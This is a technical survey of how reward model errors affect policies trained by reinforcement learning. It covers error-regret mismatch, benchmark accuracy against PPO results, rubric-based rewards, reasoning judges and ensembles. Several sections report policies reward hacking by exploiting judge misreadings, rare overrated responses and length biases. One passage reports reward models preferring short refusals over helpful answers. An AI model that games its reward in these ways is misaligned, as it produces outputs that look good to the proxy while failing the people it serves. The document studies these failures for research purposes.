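A reward model with a low average error can still train a bad policy if its errors fall on rare responses. Suppose that true rewards range from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives a score of 1.5 to one type of response that is worth 0.5. This type makes up 1% of the training data, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.01, and the reward model orders at least 98% of randomly drawn pairs correctly. But a policy that fully maximises the score will produce only the overrated type, and earn a true reward of 0.5 when it could have earned 1.

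Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret as the ground-truth reward lost by using a policy instead of the best one, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. In this example, the regret is 0.5. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

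Their positive result requires the data to give every possible response to every prompt some probability. A small enough average error then guarantees low regret, but "small enough" depends on the rarest response. For one prompt and a single reply, the condition is roughly

average error < 0.71 × probability of the rarest response × permitted regret,

with the error measured as a fraction of the reward's range. If no response is rarer than the overrated type, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.0007, which is 14 times smaller than the 0.01 in the example. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the limit is about 0.00000007. Language models can produce so many different responses that no developer could meet such a condition.

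A related guarantee applies when training penalizes the policy for moving away from where it started. If the data again cover everything, the error is small enough, and the starting policy is not already the best available under the penalty, the trained policy will have less regret than the starting policy, though it may still not be a good policy.

Fluri and colleagues prove that, when the permitted error is fixed in advance, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy produces only responses that are rare enough in the data. Collecting different data may not help. If there are 100 bad styles of answer with no response in common, at least one makes up 1% or less of any dataset, so a reward model can misjudge that style and still have an average error of 0.01. Their example of such a style is a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

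A KL penalty does not remove the problem either. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β is now the penalty's coefficient. Suppose the overrated type starts at 1%, and every other response scores 1. With a β of 0.1, the overrated type rises to 60% of the policy's output. With a β of 0.5, it rises to only 2.7%, but a penalty that strong also limits real improvements. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty, the mismatch can return if a bad response is rare enough.

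These results concern the worst case. The proofs show that a bad reward model can fit the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in many styles would probably penalise the one with the emojis too. The researchers call their results weak evidence about current methods and expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. The results do establish that low average error alone is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise.

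### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training takes a long time to raise the ground-truth reward by a given amount if the reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses have little variance. Small changes to the policy then barely change its average score. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this variance because it ignores the distances between scores.

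Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four replies, whose ground-truth rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A compressed reward model scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which ranks every pair correctly. A spread-out reward model scores them 1, 0, 2 and 3, which swaps the worst two. If each reply's probability has its own parameter, plain policy-gradient training on the spread-out scores initially raises the ground-truth reward 80 times as fast as training on the compressed scores.

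This depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the compressed model would give the same advantages as the true rewards, and the true reward would rise 25% faster than with the spread-out model.

The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate a weak policy's good and bad answers but give nearly the same score to everything a stronger policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that different reward models can therefore work best for different starting policies. A benchmark can't capture this if it scores reward models without considering the policy they will train.

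### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally bad. Shang and colleagues instead examine how each error affects training, and find that some do no harm and a few help. They base their analysis on the fact that, in the simplest case, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

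Suppose an excellent response is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre response is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and 79 bad responses are worth −1 and have a probability of 1% each. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the excellent and mediocre responses are 1.62 and 1.42. Each response's logit changes in proportion to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response's logit therefore rises about 18 times as fast, and the excellent response at first becomes less likely, even though every reward is correct.

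If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training doesn't push the policy towards it, and the excellent response becomes more likely from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best response is initially rare enough. But if the mediocre response resembles the best one, moving towards it need not slow the policy's progress towards the best one.

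| Effect | Error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores above the best one | The policy learns to produce the bad response, which is reward hacking |
| Harmful | A common bad response gets a middling score | The policy can stall there before it finds the best response |
| Benign | A response that is not among the best gets a wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Training still makes it less likely |
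| Benign | A response that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | It has almost no influence on the updates |
| Beneficial | A common, mediocre response gets a low score | The policy does not stall there |

Errors on rare responses are benign in Shang and colleagues' analysis but the most dangerous kind in Fluri and colleagues', because the two assume different lengths of training. Fluri and colleagues assume a policy that has fully maximised its objective, while Shang and colleagues show that a rare response has little influence over a limited period. Their result requires the response's starting probability to be below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that has no effect in a short run could dominate if training continues.

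The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy that scores each response with a linear function of fixed features. A language model shares parameters across thousands of prompts and learns from gradients estimated from samples, so the categories suggest what an error might do but can't be used to label each error in practice.

The results of one experiment with a real language model roughly matched the prediction. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the outset, the model could end up learning only that one if it got half a point for each, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, and a model that never satisfies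 both constraints learns nothing from a reward that requires both.

The researchers also used the categories to define a measure of reward-model quality, harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ordering as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the measure is only a slightly better way to choose a reward model.

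### Best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in use. They tested 113 reward models from RewardBench 2 on best-of-N selection. For each question, the reward model picked one of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The questions came from seven evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

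That figure comes from favourable conditions. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less. The result shows that benchmark accuracy separates reward models that are good at choosing responses from those that are bad at it when the choice matters.

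The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained model's scores on nine evaluations. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained directly on preferences, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
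|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Reward model accuracy mattered at the bottom of the range, where the worst model lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Policy scores levelled off once the reward model's benchmark score passed about 50. Among the nine matched reward models, the one that produced the best policy had the second-lowest benchmark score.

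The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting from 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. The mismatch in origin was small, since Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain because there were only five mismatched reward models and one policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

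The levelling off may be less clear in ordinary use. For each reward model, the team ran training with a variety of settings and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluations themselves. This leaves out any later decline of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured. A developer without a ground-truth test could not tell when to stop training, so a more accurate reward model might help by delaying that decline.

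Personalized RewardBench, a newer benchmark, has not clearly done better at predicting how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results from PPO and 0.26 with results from best-of-N. Six reward models ranked at random would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues present the benchmark as a faithful predictor, and it beat two earlier personalised benchmarks, but this is too little evidence for choosing a reward model by its score.

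### Better accuracy and better robots

In robotics, more accurate rewards have led to better policies. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of its attempt. They used versions of the reward models from several stages of training to train policies on three simulated tasks. The lower a reward model's average error on held-out attempts, the more often the trained policy succeeded, with a correlation of 0.83.

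They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that neither reward model had seen. On the team's benchmark, RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.67 points, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a larger general model for robotics, had 0.91.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
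| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, so 50% is ten successes and 10% is two. The order is the same on both tasks, but two learned reward models are not enough to show how performance changes with accuracy. The experiment does show that a reward can be well short of perfect and still be useful. RoboReward 8B's rewards were off by two thirds of a point on average, yet training with them raised the success rate on the drawer task by 70 percentage points, compared with 80 for a person's rewards.

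Partial credit helped the robots, although it could hold back the language model with two constraints. In the simulated tasks, policies trained much faster on learned progress scores than on learned success-or-failure verdicts. True success-or-failure rewards from the simulator worked at least as well as the progress scores, so the yes-or-no format did not cause the slower learning. One explanation is that a wrong verdict flips the whole reward, while a wrong progress score is often off by only a point.

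### What could reconcile the results

The robot and language studies conflict less when we account for the range of reward model accuracy they tested. The simulated robot tasks included a reward model with no training for the task and others at early stages of training. Language policies also improved with better reward models over a similarly wide range, from 6.1 to about 50 on RewardBench 2. The robot study may have covered the range where policies still improve as reward models become more accurate, and most of the PPO runs may have covered the range where they no longer do.

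How well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results also depends on the prompts and responses used to measure it. Lee and colleagues tested their simulated reward models on attempts at the same tasks the policies were later trained on. RewardBench 2 uses responses from many language models to prompts that the trained policy may never see. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. That would also help explain the trouble with the Llama-based reward models, which may have been accurate in general but less accurate on the responses a Tulu policy wrote during training.

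Best-of-16 selection avoids much of this difficulty because it stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8. It chooses among 16 responses sampled from that policy, so an overrated response with a probability of one in a million will almost never be among them. PPO can make that response more likely with every update. Less accurate rewards may also suffice for robots because there are fewer ways to appear to have opened a drawer than to appear to have written a good essay. The two lines of research differ in all these respects, so comparing them cannot show which matters most.

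No single level of accuracy is enough for every use. A reward model that selects well from 16 responses may fail after thousands of PPO updates, and one that trains a weak policy well may give a stronger policy almost nothing to learn from. A developer can test for both problems by sampling responses from the policy at several points in training and having people compare them. If the reward model becomes less accurate on the newest responses, or gives them all similar scores, its benchmark score is no longer a good measure of how well it can train that policy.

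## Specifying the reward more fully with rubrics, checks and new labels

The main options for improving an inaccurate reward model are to write down what a good answer contains, let a judge model reason before it scores, collect more comparisons, label the policy's newest responses, or correct a known bias. Several of these have improved benchmark scores or produced better policies, but none removes the need for a proxy.

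### A medical answer as a checklist

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of smaller questions. In an example that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 65-kilogram patient has severely acidic blood, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. A language model turned the reference answer into seven criteria. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

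reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is the mark for criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9 and were worded so that avoiding the mistake earned credit.

The table applies these weights to two invented answers. One shows its arithmetic and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but leaves out the calculation.

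| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with arithmetic | Safe dose, no arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
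| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The safe answer gets only a slightly higher reward. If the judge gives the dangerous full-dose answer credit for its calculation steps, even though that answer never notes the lower dose, its reward rises to 0.51, above the safe answer's.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Rubrics can also supplement such checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

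### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked better than the weighted sum, but we can't see how the judge weighted the criteria.

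| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points and a rubric alone added 8.1, while a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. So the rubric helps, but much of its benefit depends on what its writer knows.

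GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain could come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular model scores highly. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because in a separate experiment on science questions, rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by about 7% relative to training on plain ratings.

### Who writes the criteria

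Written criteria can specify what to reward when a comparison between replies leaves it ambiguous. For example, scoring a reply on whether it acknowledges the panicking speaker's fear rewards sympathy rather than length. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics made judges of every size more accurate at picking the better medical answer, and the smallest judges improved most.

The benefit depends on having the right criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 response pairs. For each prompt, human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. Each judge then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a self-written rubric, and with the human-written one.

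| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges score lower because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap between the judges' own rubrics and the human ones is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

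In one case, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate, but the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. Rubrics generated by five different methods included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric.

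Extra computation did not fix this. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria but only 58.0% with its own full rubric.

These results seem to conflict with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where model-written rubrics trained a policy about as well as human ones. But the model that wrote those rubrics had seen a reference answer, and the policy scored about 4 points lower when the rubrics were written without one. Expert information therefore seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) also suggests this. Scores from model-written rubrics had rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.55 with scores from human-written ones, and the correlation was highest when the model could first consult rubrics for similar questions.

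### Misread criteria, omissions and weights

Even a rubric written by experts is a proxy, because a judge has to interpret it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how policies exploit this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that three frontier models all rejected.

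This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with GPT-4o mini. It stayed between 15% and 28% with GPT-OSS-120B and did not rise. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept improving.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a criterion, as with the calculation steps in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related point or a mention of the general topic.

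The wording of a rubric can also mislead a judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined rubric levels described in absolute terms, such as "Entirely accurate". One judge seldom chose the top level for factuality, although human raters often did. Another judge chose it for 70 of 117 answers, while human raters chose it for 50 of 120.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested several rubrics on a fixed set of 72 reports, 24 of them correct. Changing what the rubric asked for moved the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to about 96%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. The choice of judge matters more in training, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

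Even a stronger judge cannot enforce criteria that the rubric omits. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy if they were given the rubric, but preferred the original if they were not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Models judging without a rubric are also proxies for human judgment, so this does not prove that people would prefer the original.

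*Eat Your Precision* (2026) explains why rubrics tend to have this effect. A rubric writer can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong, so each extra sentence in an answer may earn credit and is unlikely to lose any. The paper proposes deducting at least as much for faults as an answer could gain by adding material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice, but this cannot penalise a fault that the full rubric omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

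A rubric's weights can also be wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 simulated the experts who decided what was essential, so the original writers may have been right in some cases.

Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice about what to reward. The two bicarbonate answers would then tie, with each meeting three of the seven criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) adds that overlapping criteria reward the same point several times. Even so, weights do not always affect training much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

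### Judges that reason before scoring

A scalar reward model outputs a number directly, while a reasoning judge, often called a generative reward model, first writes an analysis. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with 8 billion parameters that could either name the better response immediately or reason first. The table compares these two modes with a scalar model built on the same base.

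| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Reasoning first | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

Reasoning helped on all three benchmarks, although the reasoning mode also received extra reinforcement learning. The scalar model was still slightly ahead on two of the three, but it had trained on roughly a thousand times as much preference data. Reasoning can therefore make up for a lack of data, but a well-trained scalar model can match it and needs much less compute to run.

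RM-Bench shows more clearly where reasoning helps. It presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In hard pairs, the incorrect response is longer or more formatted, and in easy pairs the correct response is. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the scalar Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B both averaged 70.1%. The reasoning model scored higher than the scalar model on hard pairs (59.5% against 46.6%) but lower on easy pairs (79.5% against 89.0%). The scalar model's lead on easy pairs may come from a preference for long, formatted responses rather than better judgement.

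Reasoning also does little to help a judge that applies the wrong criteria. On RubricBench, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model RM-R1 scored 44.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter scalar model ArmoRM scored 50.3%.

The extra computation matters most in training. For a group of 16 responses, a scalar model computes 16 scores, but a judge that compares every pair writes 120 analyses. Some systems reduce this work by reasoning only when a quick verdict is uncertain. Xue and colleagues sample several quick answers and skip the longer reasoning if at least 80% agree, which happened for about 58% of benchmark items. Wu and colleagues' model reasons only when it has low confidence in its immediate verdict. This used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning, with almost no change in average accuracy.

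### More and better preference data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the largest effort of this kind covered here. Its two-stage pipeline uses human supervision to maintain quality and language-model judges, guided by people, to process more data than people could alone. The pipeline started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million, which the team used to train eight scalar reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

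The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. In the team's ablations, the curated data also outperformed every existing preference mixture. The dataset's size alone could produce that result, so the team's test of the second-stage filtering is more direct evidence of whether curation helps.

Skywork's earlier dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and the later one was more than 300 times as large. Between the earlier and later reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, scores on benchmarks from outside the project rose by 11 points on RewardBench 2 but by only 4.5 on RMGAP. These results suggest that the extra data helped the model judge general quality much more than implied preferences, though other changes in training may have contributed.

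A study of five reward models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and the style of particular language models (cited in Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

### New labels on the current policy's outputs

A general dataset, however large, contains few responses from the policy a developer is about to train. No dataset could cover everything the policy might write, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length (Pan et al.). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

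Relabelling addresses the distribution shift that occurs as training changes the policy. The developer periodically samples responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them, and updates the reward model before training continues. If the policy has begun to write long, cold replies to nervous speakers, labellers will see those replies and can reject them. The developer does not have to predict this failure, because it appears in the sampled responses.

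The main cost of relabelling is expert time, which the developer has to pay for in every round. At the pace of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, 1,000 comparisons would take about 80 hours, and ten rounds of that size would take about 800. Training must either wait for each batch of labels or continue with an outdated reward model. Judge models could label the responses faster, but their errors would enter the new data. Relabelling would also preserve any mistake that the labellers share.

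Rubrics can become outdated in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work arguing that criteria written before training miss failures that emerge as the policy changes. They also offer a cheap warning sign that could help developers decide when to pay for new labels. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models scored the policy highest. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

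### Correcting a known bias

Some faults in reward models are known well enough to target directly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Their method, called patterning, changes how much each existing comparison counts in training, so it needs no new labels.

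They first trained a reward model on 74,508 comparisons from the earlier Skywork dataset, using Gemma 2 9B as the base. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters and measured how the loss on each training comparison varied with the loss on each difficulty level of RM-Bench. This gives a susceptibility,

χ = −Cov(loss on RM-Bench level, loss on comparison − average training loss).

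If the versions that do well on a comparison also tend to do well on hard pairs, χ is negative for that level, and giving the comparison more weight should reduce the loss on hard pairs. Wang and colleagues solved for the weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on normal and hard ones, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those comparisons they reversed the original labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

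| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted by difficulty and domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The first reweighting raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14.2 points but lowered it on easy ones by 14.0, which shows that the reward model relied less on style. It did not get better at recognising correct answers, since accuracy on normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, fell slightly. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 36 points for chat but by only 0.3 for code.

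For safety prompts that a model should answer, reweighting lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2%, because the reward model often preferred a short refusal to a long, helpful answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which the preferred response was at least twice as long as the rejected refusal. Patterning had given these comparisons an average weight of only 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

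Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no training. Its best gain on hard pairs in its main tests was 10.3 points, on a different reward model. But a developer can reuse patterning's weights on other models. The weights from the 9B model raised hard-pair accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

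Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They also did not train policies with the corrected reward models. The method can correct only biases that a benchmark already measures, such as a preference for long answers.

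## Combining several estimates of the same goal

A developer who can't find every fault in a reward model can train several and combine their scores, hoping their errors will differ. How to combine the scores depends on what they measure. If they are noisy estimates of one goal, disagreement means at least one is wrong, which calls for averaging or caution. Scores that measure different goals can disagree and all be right, so the developer has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

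Suppose one reply to a medical question scores 9 and 1 out of ten, and another scores 5 and 5. If both scores estimate accuracy, the uneven reply is risky because at least one estimate is badly wrong, and a doctor's check would help. If the scores measure accuracy and brevity, the uneven reply is accurate but long, and many patients would prefer it. A developer who ranked replies by their lower score would reject it as if its accuracy were in doubt. The opposite mistake is to treat two estimates of accuracy as separate goals. The developer might then keep the uneven reply for users who care more about the first score, but no such users exist because everyone wants the same accuracy.

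### Mean, median, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

A reward model ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same goal. Eisenstein and colleagues tested four ways to combine the scores of five models. The table applies these four methods to three invented responses.

| Combined score | Overrated by one model (−0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 5.0) | Agreed (0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9) | Underrated by one model (2, 2, 2, 2, −3) |
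|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | −0.2 | 0.7 | −3.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

Only the mean ranks the overrated response above the agreed one, so a policy could raise its mean score by exploiting a single faulty model. The minimum and the mean minus standard deviation prevent this, but they also reject the underrated response, which four of the five models score highest. The median handles all three cases, though it would fail if three models shared an error.

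These comparisons assume that the models' scores have the same zero point. A Bradley–Terry model determines scores only up to a constant C(x) for each prompt, and this constant may differ between models in the ensemble. Rankings by the mean are unaffected, because the mean shifts equally for every response to the prompt. But suppose the fifth model, which gave the overrated response 5.0 and the agreed one 0.9, scored every response to this prompt 10 points lower. It would fit the preference data equally well, but the minimum would now be −5.0 for the overrated response and −9.1 for the agreed one, so the ranking by minimum would depend only on the faulty model. The median would become the second-lowest of the other four models' scores, because the fifth model's score would always be the lowest.

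To fix the constant, Eisenstein and colleagues added 0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which pushes the average of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This zero point is arbitrary, but that doesn't matter for an ensemble as long as all its members share it.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models in their seed experiment. Some combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five that shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds. Each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, a task known as TL;DR. A larger reward model then judged how often the pick beat a summary sampled from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates were:

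| Combined score | Different pretraining seeds | Different fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Single reward models averaged 85.3%. Which models were combined mattered more than the formula used to combine them, and the mean was usually the best formula or close to it. On this task, the more cautious formulas did slightly better only with smaller reward models.

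The benefit of averaging depends on how independent the errors are. If k models have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Averaging five models leaves 84% of a single model's variance if their correlation is 0.8, and 60% if it is 0.5. Adding more models can never bring the remaining fraction below the correlation itself. This is a good reason to vary the pretraining, though pretraining five language models is expensive.

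The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. As a check, the team used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the results for the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles over single models.

Ensembles also delayed overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. On the helpful-dialogue task, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.025 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from 2.32 to 2.25 for policies trained with single 3-billion-parameter reward models, but raised it from 2.55 to 2.65 for policies trained with an ensemble over pretraining seeds. Ensembles of weak models still failed. On Reddit summaries, reducing the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 for an ensemble of 220-million-parameter models.

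### Errors that survive averaging

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members make, so when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models, their Reddit summaries still doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled, although the human labels only slightly favoured copying.

Averaging reward models can preserve a preference that only a majority of them share. Only three of the five dialogue reward models had made lists far more common when used alone, but the average still favored lists, and the policy trained on that average used them in about half of its responses.

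A penalty for disagreement does not help much with errors like these. If all five models score a 200-word summary too highly by the same amount, the standard deviation of their scores is zero, and so is the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where reinforcement learning can take the policy.

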